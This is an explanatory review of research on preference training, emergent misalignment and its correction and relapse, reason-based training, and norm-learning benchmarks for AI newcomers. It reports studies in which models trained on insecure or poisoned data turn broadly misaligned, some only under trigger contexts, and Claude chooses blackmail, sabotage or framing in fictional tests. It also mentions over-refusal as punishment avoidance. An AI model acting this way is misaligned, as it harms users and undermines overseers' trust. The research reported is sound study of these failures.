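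Take the journalists and quizmasters again. Let X be an answer with a warning that it may be out of date, and Y the same answer without one. Journalists supply 70% of the comparisons and prefer the warning 90% of the time. Quizmasters supply the other 30% and prefer it 20% of the time. Overall support for the warning is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

If the starting model answers with and without a warning equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal model adds a warning more than 99.9% of the time, for both journalists and quizmasters. If the prompts showed who was asking, the optimal model would almost always warn journalists and would warn quizmasters about once in a million answers. Raters would then get the answer they prefer 87% of the time instead of 69%.

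The outcome also depends on which group happens to supply more data:

| Journalists' share of comparisons | Overall support for a warning | Answers with a warning, β = 1 | Answers with a warning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 41% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 62% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 70% | 69% | 69% | 99.97% |

Both groups' preferences stay the same throughout this table. At a low β, recruiting a few more quizmasters is enough to switch the model from nearly always warning to rarely warning.

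Children who learned an invented language also replaced a mixture with a simple rule, but the extra word in that language appeared unpredictably, so there was no pattern for them to learn. The raters' choices do follow a pattern, but the data omit the context needed to see it. A child would have some of that context, because she would know that people asked for warnings in one room and laughed at them in another.

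### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model. This includes the rater's identity and lapses of judgment, as well as the unrecorded setting.

They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. In this case, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers:

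BC(a) = average over all b of P(a over b)

When the hidden influences are random and affect every answer in the same way, the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit to raters. Ordinary carelessness therefore does little harm if there are enough comparisons. In other cases the two rankings can differ, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

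The paper's example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average when the chatbot mentions it, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot stop mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

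They then looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labelling which half each comparison came from. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

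| Comparisons used in training | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had learned most of what raters found helpful, but it still favoured the harmful answer in a quarter of the jailbreaks. Its training data did not show when harmlessness should take priority over helpfulness.

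To address this, the researchers estimate a range of scores for each answer, then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. In one version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value showed that information was missing, even though the method had no access to that information. But a low r² doesn't identify the cause, because careless raters would also widen the range of scores.

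A developer can also be cautious and judge each answer by the low end of its range of scores. In the more successful version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks for which the harmful answer scored higher to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the standard model's.

### What raters expect of the model

Two raters who want the same outcome can still choose differently if they disagree about what the AI is able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives well and worse if it drives badly. A rater who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may lead the car to drive off the cliff.

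They propose a model of choice that resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the value of an action depends on what the rater expects the system to do next. Suppose a safe move is worth nothing, while a risky one leads to a situation where the system will gain or lose a point. A rater who expects the system to gain the point 70% of the time values the risky move at +0.4, while one who expects it to do so 30% of the time values the move at −0.4 and prefers the safe one.

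In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities. In simulations, training usually worked best when raters' beliefs were close to an ideal that takes the system's limits into account, and it often went less well when raters assumed the system would behave perfectly.

These beliefs are another kind of hidden context, and they probably change during a project. The people who trained virtual dogs praised the dogs less as the dogs improved. Raters who watch a coding assistant get better may likewise stop preferring the version that makes a backup before every change. Their early and late choices would then contradict each other, even though they wanted working code the whole time.

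### Separate norms for separate communities

If developers know the context, they can give it to the preference model. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, did this for 45 communities on Reddit, where members vote comments up or down. They assumed that communities judge comments by the same 19 traits, including humour, politeness and respect for tradition, but weight those traits differently.

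To measure each trait, the researchers had a large language model rewrite comments at different levels of that trait, changing as little else as possible. The rewritten pairs should therefore differ in only one trait, which addresses the problem of polite answers always being longer. They then trained a preference model to weight the traits depending on the discussion. Scholarly communities favoured long answers, support groups favoured empathy, and a community about malicious compliance favoured sarcasm.

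The resulting model was 46.6% more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting which of two comments got more votes. This comparison overstates what the traits contribute, because GPT-4o only received a prompt, while the other model learned from Reddit votes. But the result does show that a preference model can learn different norms for different groups when it has evidence of which group it is judging for.

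Many communities have no votes or ratings to learn from. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, used the replies that a community had let stand. Their method converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scores a new reply x by its closeness to accepted replies x₁ to xₖ from the k most similar discussions:

score(x) = log of the average of K(x, xⱼ)

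K is high when two replies are close together and approaches zero as the distance between them grows. The method pairs high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones and uses these pairs in place of human choices for direct preference optimization. Comparing a reply only with replies from similar discussions worked better than comparing it with everything the community had accepted, which suggests that norms vary within a community too.

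Gerard and Volkova applied the method to forums including eating disorder support groups and Russian-language groups documenting conflict. Human annotators and subject experts preferred the resulting answers to those of models trained or prompted in more conventional ways.

Learning from accepted replies has a weakness similar to that of a newcomer's learning from people who comply. A reply that nobody has tried gets the same low score as one that moderators always delete. Gerard and Volkova also warn that acceptance isn't endorsement, since it partly reflects who runs a forum and who feels free to speak there. From an eating disorder group, a model could learn to give advice that members tolerate but doctors would consider dangerous.

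### How much retraining a correction takes

Later feedback can also contradict earlier feedback, for example when developers notice an unwanted behaviour and train the model to do the opposite. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons at once reflects only how many favour each behaviour, but a model fine-tuned in successive stages can change much faster.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started with a version of GPT-4o that had learned general misconduct from 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misconduct to 0.1%, or a single ambiguous answer. Training it for the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

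The researchers, who work at OpenAI, also suggest why so few examples are enough. They found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the retrained models. If bad examples mostly strengthen a persona that the model already had, the correction only has to weaken that persona again rather than undo 6,000 separate lessons.

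The recovery was uneven, as one would expect from the children's "goed" errors. After 180 training steps, some kinds of misconduct were still above their original level on a broader set of tests. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original task reverses more of the damage, while training on another topic mainly stops it from spreading.

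Some fast recoveries may be partly an illusion. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but the good and bad examples differed in length, which explained most of the effect. After matching the lengths, the researchers could make models misaligned and then aligned again in repeated cycles. Length is a less likely explanation when both sets of answers are code, as in the secure-code experiment, but health advice differs from code in many ways besides being harmless.

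### Removed or only masked

A corrected model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its bad training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model trained on all 10,000 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

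In one retrained model, the remaining misconduct was concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the average made it look milder than it was.

Mixing the good and bad examples together hid far more of the misaligned behaviour. When 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation, GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Training on good examples afterwards therefore seems to remove much more of the behaviour than diluting the bad examples does.

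The researchers saw the same effect with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and for other dishes without one. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when someone wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip.

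Dubiński and colleagues' models readily fitted contradictory examples to their contexts, as a model would need to do to satisfy both journalists and quizmasters. But they drew the boundary between contexts in the wrong place. The poison in the training data was only in fish recipes, yet the models also behaved badly when asked about boredom on boats.

Internal measurements may give an earlier warning than questioning the model. Wang and colleagues found that when 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona was already noticeably more active, but their tests still showed no misconduct.

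### Relapse

Even a thorough correction may not last if developers keep training the model. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe answers started out safest, but their safety scores fell fastest and ended up lowest. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

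Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the softer spring further, and in their theory a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as the safety training, new training should disturb what the model learned from the safety data about a thousand times as much as what it learned from pretraining. The theory treats all the data as if the model had learned it at once, so it can't fully describe training in stages. In the experiments, though, the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

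These results are the reverse of those in the punching experiment, but the two are only loosely comparable. The boys who persisted longest had received mixed rewards, while Ji and colleagues gave their models consistent examples and varied only the number. Their experiments don't show whether mixed feedback makes a model's habit easier or harder to break.

Newer experiments suggest that the method of correction matters more than the spring analogy implies. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers were misaligned. They corrected it in several ways, then trained it on insecure code again.

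| Method of correction | Misaligned right after correction | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| Reinforcement learning from half-finished bad answers | 1.02% | under 2% |

For the last method, the researchers saved misaligned answers, cut them off at random points and had the model continue them. They rewarded the model for turning a bad start into a good answer. Models corrected in the ordinary way rarely practise this, because they learn from answers that are good from the first word. But the method wasn't always best: when a smaller model had learned to follow hints pointing to wrong answers in a multiple-choice test, the correction from ordinary fine-tuning lasted better after the model was given many new examples of this cheating.

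Harmless training can also partly bring a behaviour back. In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B had learned to follow such hints too, and did so on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected examples reduced this to 5.9%, but training on unrelated reasoning problems then raised it to 11.1%. The misconduct learned from insecure code did not return after such training.

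A rise like this can happen even when a correction isn't wearing off. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several ways of making models ignore misleading cues. After further harmless training, the corrected versions of one model, Gemma, lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the original model also began to follow cues more often. After subtracting that increase, the researchers could no longer detect a relapse in any of the corrected versions.

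### Training that includes reasons

The reasons for a rule should help a child see where it applies. Several recent experiments tested whether reasons also help models apply what they learn to new situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate dropped to about 3%.

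A much smaller dataset, in which a user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, produced a similar improvement. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. The rate after training was 19% without the rewriting step and about 1% with it. But rewriting can improve an answer in many ways besides adding reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

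Anthropic's work on "model spec midtraining" tests this more directly. The method trains a model on documents about its intended principles before training it on any examples of the behaviour. The researchers trained two models on different explanations for the same preferences about cheese. One set of documents attributed them to a concern for affordability, the other to a preference for American products. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical examples, and each model generalized in line with the explanation in its documents. The explanation helped determine the scope of the preference, which the examples alone had left open, much as the developmental argument predicts.

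de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. They then counted how often it did this when answering other kinds of question.

| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" | 94.5% |
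| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The researchers call the sentence about boxes a reason, but it is closer to a general rule, such as "We don't run in the stairs". It widened the behaviour, whereas the mother's remark about going to Grandpa's house narrowed the ban on toys. The researchers have no explanation for why the irrelevant sentence had more than half as much effect. Other filler sentences worked less well, but all of them increased boxing, so researchers who compare answers with and without reasons can attribute to the reasons an effect that almost any extra text would have had.

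In a richer test, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to show concern for animals. Training on answers that explained this concern had more effect than training on answers that gave the same advice for practical reasons. The trained model still didn't mention animals when answering programming questions, where the concern was irrelevant.

All of these models learned to write answers. The closest evidence about models that judge answers, as a reward model does, comes from *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025). Researchers trained a model to rate how natural answers sounded. When the training data included explanations for the ratings, one such model made smaller errors on five of seven datasets and slightly larger errors on the other two. This modest gain doesn't show whether explanations would help a reward model sort out contradictory choices.

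A reason given for a behaviour can also become part of the context that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment in which users asked for flawed code for teaching, this time training GPT-4.1. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class. The model had still learned the misconduct, but the stated purpose had confined much of it to prompts that resembled that purpose.

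Models may keep good behaviour longer if they first learn the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from training Claude on documents about its principles persisted through later reinforcement learning. De la Fuente and Conmy took two models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to be less self-interested, then trained them further on harmless, unrelated instructions. The model trained only on example answers lost up to 88% of the improvement, while the one first trained on documents about the principles lost at most 39%. They ran this comparison only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

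## Interactive tests: language models as newcomers to a community

Developers can't train a model on every norm it will meet. A model that joins a company's chat channel, or works alongside other AI agents, has to pick up the local rules from what others do and how they react. Two overlapping teams at Johns Hopkins University tested how well models do this by making them newcomers to invented communities.

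### Why the norms are invented

Models such as GPT-4.5 have already learned everyday norms very well. If one of them keeps quiet in a simulated library, nobody can tell whether it learned the norm there or beforehand.

Compliance with a familiar norm can also reflect a model's existing habits rather than learning. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats whose members followed an unstated norm. Compliance averaged 99% when the norm was to address people informally and 64% when it was to address them formally. The 99% is poor evidence that the models learned the norm, because they tend to be informal anyway.

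Both Johns Hopkins tests therefore use arbitrary norms, which the researchers call "silly rules". Real communities have many of them, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. A newcomer can't work out from general knowledge that everyone in a particular café has to leave by the left door.

Testing with invented norms makes success easier to interpret than failure. Someone entering a real library has a short list of likely rules in mind, and Bayesian rule induction depends on having such a list. The list is much less useful for learning an invented norm, so a model that fails to learn one might still learn the norms of an ordinary office.

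### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, built a debating community with two established members, both GPT-5 Nano, that follow a norm in every message. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a weaker model that answers difficult multiple-choice questions much better when it can read the members' reasoning. If the newcomer's last message satisfies the norm, the members share their reasoning. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer has 50 questions to learn the norm. It mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more.

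A program can check whether a message follows each of the 48 norms. The researchers adapted 38 of the norms from a test of instruction-following. These include using the word "consider", writing fewer than 30 words, ending with "(end)" and using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve made-up words. One is to start every message with "gramblix", and another is to write "drendal" instead of "and".

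In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to help it. It rarely followed the norm, even when the newcomer was a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory isn't enough and that a model needs a separate component for inferring norms.

But this newcomer's instructions never mentioned a norm. They told it to find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue if the others wouldn't engage, which suggests being friendlier rather than looking for a missing symbol. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) measured the effect of mentioning one. Eight models read 38 group-chat transcripts in which the members followed an unstated norm, and wrote the next message in each. On average, the models complied in 33.2% of the chats with an ordinary prompt, and in 46.1% when the prompt mentioned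 that a local pattern or norm might apply. Claude Fable 5 went from 47.4% to 81.6%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. Some of the newcomer's failure with memory alone may therefore come from not looking for a norm.

Wynn and colleagues then added one of four components that rewrite the newcomer's message before the members see it.

| Component | How it works |
|---|---|
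| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match sample conversations between members |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to satisfy it |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, describes the norm, then rewrites |
| Theory of mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm to be, forms a hypothesis, then rewrites |

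These components helped a great deal, but how much they helped depended on the model running them. Messages followed the norm 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit, which never puts the norm into words, did best overall at 61%. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3, probably because a wrong description of the norm spoils every later message.

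Small insertions, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, were the easiest norms (61%), and exact word counts were among the hardest (17%). Other differences were unrelated to difficulty. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 followed the norm of starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time and "zorbax" 2% of the time. The two norms differ only in the nonsense word, so a learner that had understood the first should have had no trouble with the second.

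Some of the scores also reflect the instructions the researchers gave the components. The Contrastive component's editing prompt specified plain text without special characters, although about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. The theory-of-mind prompt excluded differences in length, although several norms are about length. The norm newcomers followed most often was to write at least three paragraphs, which chat models frequently do without any norm.

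### Copying quirks along with the norm

A newcomer who sees a colleague put a star in every message has to decide whether the star is required or just the colleague's habit. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members quirks that nobody enforced, such as using a star or the word "side". They counted how often the newcomer copied at least one of these quirks.

The combinations of component and model that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. Many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm, though this comparison is a little unfair because copying any one of several quirks counted. Combinations that used either of the two components based on sanctions, Contrastive and theory of mind, copied quirks somewhat less.

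The components' written descriptions show what went wrong. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The theory-of-mind component's description included this norm, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements. It even gave each an invented purpose, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists.

This looks like children's over-imitation at the puzzle box, and at this stage it may even be sensible. If the newcomer isn't sure which habit is the norm, copying all of them is the safe choice, because an unnecessary star does no harm but members won't help if a required one is missing.

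To make copying more demanding, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its component about the limit, and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet. Preschoolers become more selective when copying is more demanding, but accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply with nearly every component and model. With Gemma 4 31B, each fell by more than half.

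The drop was largest where copying had been most common, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the newcomers kept copying despite the disadvantage. This inference is plausible but indirect, because a symbol is also harder to spot in a transcript full of sonnets and timelines, and norm-following could therefore fall even in a newcomer that copied none of them. The number of sonnets the newcomer wrote would be better evidence of copying.

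Two of the components were also unlikely to be selective. Direct Edit's instructions were to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which included the quirks. The theory-of-mind component received the members' replies without labels showing who wrote each one, which made it hard to identify a star as one member's habit.

The Contrastive component provides stronger evidence of a real failure. Its instructions were to find the smallest rule that explained the difference between members and the newcomer, and they defined a norm as something whose absence leads to exclusion. In one community where the norm was to include a star, it still produced the rule that every message had to contain "velmish".

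### A grid world with public sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses movement instead of conversation. The newcomer enters a café drawn as a grid, together with five to nine other agents. It has to do something there, such as order at the counter or take a seat, and then leave. At each step, it moves one square or waits. Nothing prevents it from breaking the norm, but if it does, a red cross marks it for one step and it loses 20 points, as many as it earns for completing both parts of the task. The other agents also get red crosses for violations, and at least one of them keeps breaking the norm so that the newcomer has violations to learn from.

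The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and writes down its current belief after each one. The researchers then fix the final belief and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the same café and three in a different building, such as a bank or a library. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the task without ever breaking the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a planner that ignored norms scored zero.

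The 50 norms fall into four families. The table shows the two best models' success rates in the café.

| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure (11) | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue at the counter forms a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% |
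| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% |
| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.0% of episodes, and none of the four smaller open models exceeded 4%. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, so the task itself was not the main obstacle. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked the norm out. What the models learned carried over fairly well to new buildings, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3%.

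The human score of 88.0% is based on the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm. If every participant had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The score confirms that people can learn these norms, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks from scratch, a separate one for each norm, for a million steps each. These networks treat a sanction only as a loss of points. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of network reached every goal in the café but mostly broke the norm on the way. With the penalties, it reached only 10.7% of its goals, and its rate of success without violations rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. It spent more than half its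 steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes it only waited. A chat model that refuses every risky-looking request avoids punishment in much the same way.

### Learning from one's own sanctions and from others'

The language models' beliefs became more accurate mainly after their own violations. They improved less when another agent broke the norm and was marked for it, and hardly at all when other agents complied. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Most of the models' improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, they kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses, but their beliefs changed little.

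In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. The model kept its belief until it received a sanction itself.

The model's memory held only the last ten steps, but on average these would have included about 31 of the contrary moves. Even if the community punished just one violation in ten, the chance of 31 in a row going unpunished would be about 4%, and the chance for all 173 roughly one in 80 million. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the rule early on.

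The way the models received the evidence may explain part of this asymmetry. The prompt stated in words when the newcomer had broken the norm, and the written memory kept up to five such incidents from before the ten-step window. Other agents' sanctions appeared only as red crosses in the image, for one step each, and the written memory left them out. Researchers could test how much this matters by putting everyone's sanctions into the text.

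Results from other settings suggest that models can learn from other agents. In Jacniacki and Bilski's group chats, the more often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen others follow the norm before their own first breach, the fewer breaches they committed afterwards. The rank correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and the four open-weight models showed no such relationship. The norms in these chats were also plausible, so the models may only have had to recognize them rather than learn them. After being sanctioned, Claude Opus 4.7 apologized or otherwise backed down 84.3% of the time. Across the six models, the rate was 80.4% after a direct rebuke but 61.4% after mockery, so the form of a sanction matters here too.

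Models can also rely on others too much. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. Each agent could look up what another had just chosen and earned. In 93.2% of comparable choices, the option that a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than any it had found itself. But when these agents could see one another's choices, they tried far fewer options as a group and earned about a fifth less than agents working alone. The task tested learning about payoffs rather than norms, but the result makes it unlikely that models generally ignore other agents.

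### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill itself to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that never succeeded in the café before training. They rewarded it for picking the right norm from a list, for choosing a permitted action, for judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, or for a mixture of the last two. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17.

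The model got much better at the exercises, even with norms it had not seen in training. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But the version trained only on those judgments still never succeeded in the café. The version trained on the mixture did best, succeeding in seven of 51 episodes (13.7%). After training, the model's beliefs still barely changed when it saw other agents comply or get sanctioned.

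Answering a question about a prepared history apparently takes a different skill from noticing the relevant evidence while trying to order a coffee. The model was very small, though, and the same training might help a larger one more.

### Do models copy everything they see?

Li and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant habit would mislead GPT-5.6 Sol. They took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly in every test episode and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. At first sight, this result contradicts the debate experiment, in which newcomers copied quirks freely.

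GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model that ran the rewriting components in the debates, and models differ in how readily they copy. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby example pointed to one answer and the rule behind all the examples pointed to another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, and most of the rest followed the rule.

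The choice of norms also favours GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate over all 50 norms was 44.0%, but the researchers tested the distraction only on norms it had already mastered, where it had little reason to look for another rule. The interesting cases are the norms it had only partly learned, where an irrelevant habit would compete with the real norm.

Both failures involved forbidden doors. In one, the model took the other agents' pauses as signs of a rule about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. A few perfect scores may have been lucky, in which case the model might have done worse on a second attempt even without a distraction. But luck doesn't explain why it based its belief on the pauses.

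The two tests measure different things. In the debates, a newcomer that adds a star counts as copying even if it also follows the norm, while in the café, a newcomer can pause after every move and still get full marks for following the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect scores therefore show only that the habit didn't make it break the norm or miss its goals, and it may still have copied the habit.

The café models' written beliefs are closer to the debate results. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, but 43% of the separate rules in its final beliefs were spurious, with no support in the norm or the instructions. For one norm, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and areas that agents had to keep clear. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate, but such additions were common.

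On the other hand, the distraction in the café was stronger in one respect, because all the other agents shared the habit, whereas each quirk in the debates was one individual's. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had more reason to mistake the habit for a norm, but it mostly didn't. It also received clearer sanctions, since a red cross marked a particular move, while "No response." applied to a whole message and didn't show what was wrong with it.

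The evidence doesn't show that language models in general copy indiscriminately. Weaker models do so in the debates, partly because of their instructions. Stronger models can keep following a familiar norm when an irrelevant habit appears, though they still tend to infer more rules than exist. A fairer comparison would make GPT-5.6 Sol the newcomer in the debates, and also count how often it copies the pauses in the café.

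Even then, the answer would apply only to the models tested. Neither of the two Johns Hopkins tests included Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since published a system card for these models, a report on their abilities and risks, which *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) cites.

### Learning in a session and learning in training

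Both tests, apart from the training experiments, measure in-context learning within a session rather than preference training. The newcomer sees the sanctions as text or images and can reason about what they mean. The extra training in the café changed the model's weights, but the rewards came from an automatic check, so it wasn't preference training either.

In-context learning and fine-tuning can lead to different generalizations from the same information. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models could often apply material more flexibly when it was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on artificial languages and found that fine-tuning worked better on new sentences like those in training, while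 the two methods did equally well on sentences of a different kind. Models favoured similar rules under both methods at first, but the rules became less similar as the models learned the language better.

Whether a model copies stars in a debate therefore doesn't determine whether it will pick up accidental features of the answers that raters prefer. The chat models in these tests had presumably all had some preference training already. To find out whether that training helps or hinders a newcomer, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it.

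## Records of deployed models

Developers can compare a model before and after each stage of training, and they have the ratings, the reward signals and the logs of what users saw. They publish little of this information, but when a released model behaves so oddly that users notice, the company sometimes explains what it thinks went wrong. These explanations cover reward signals in commercial use, which the training experiments left out. However, nobody designed the episodes as experiments, and the company chose which figures to publish.

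### Goblins outside the nerdy setting

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them. OpenAI staff checked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit, which later inspired one of the behaviours in Zhao and colleagues' persona experiments.

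Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt asking the model to be a playful, wise mentor. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it.

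One reward signal in training encouraged the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, this signal tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI wanted playful answers, and mentioning a goblin is an easy way to sound playful. The children at the puzzle box similarly copied features of a successful performance that were irrelevant to its purpose.

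OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins increased during training by nearly the same proportion without it. Under the formula for preference training, a bonus for goblins multiplies their odds by the same factor wherever the bonus applies, so OpenAI would have seen roughly equal proportional growth if it had rewarded goblins under every prompt. Goblins stayed rarer in ordinary conversations mainly because they started out rarer there. For example, suppose goblins start out in 0.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others, and both rates grow two and a half times, to 2% and 0.025%. The gap in percentage points widens, which makes the habit look more confined to the Nerdy prompt even though both rates grew by the same factor.

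This fits the prediction about one-sided data. The system prompt marked the context clearly, but OpenAI describes no training that penalized mentions of goblins in other contexts.

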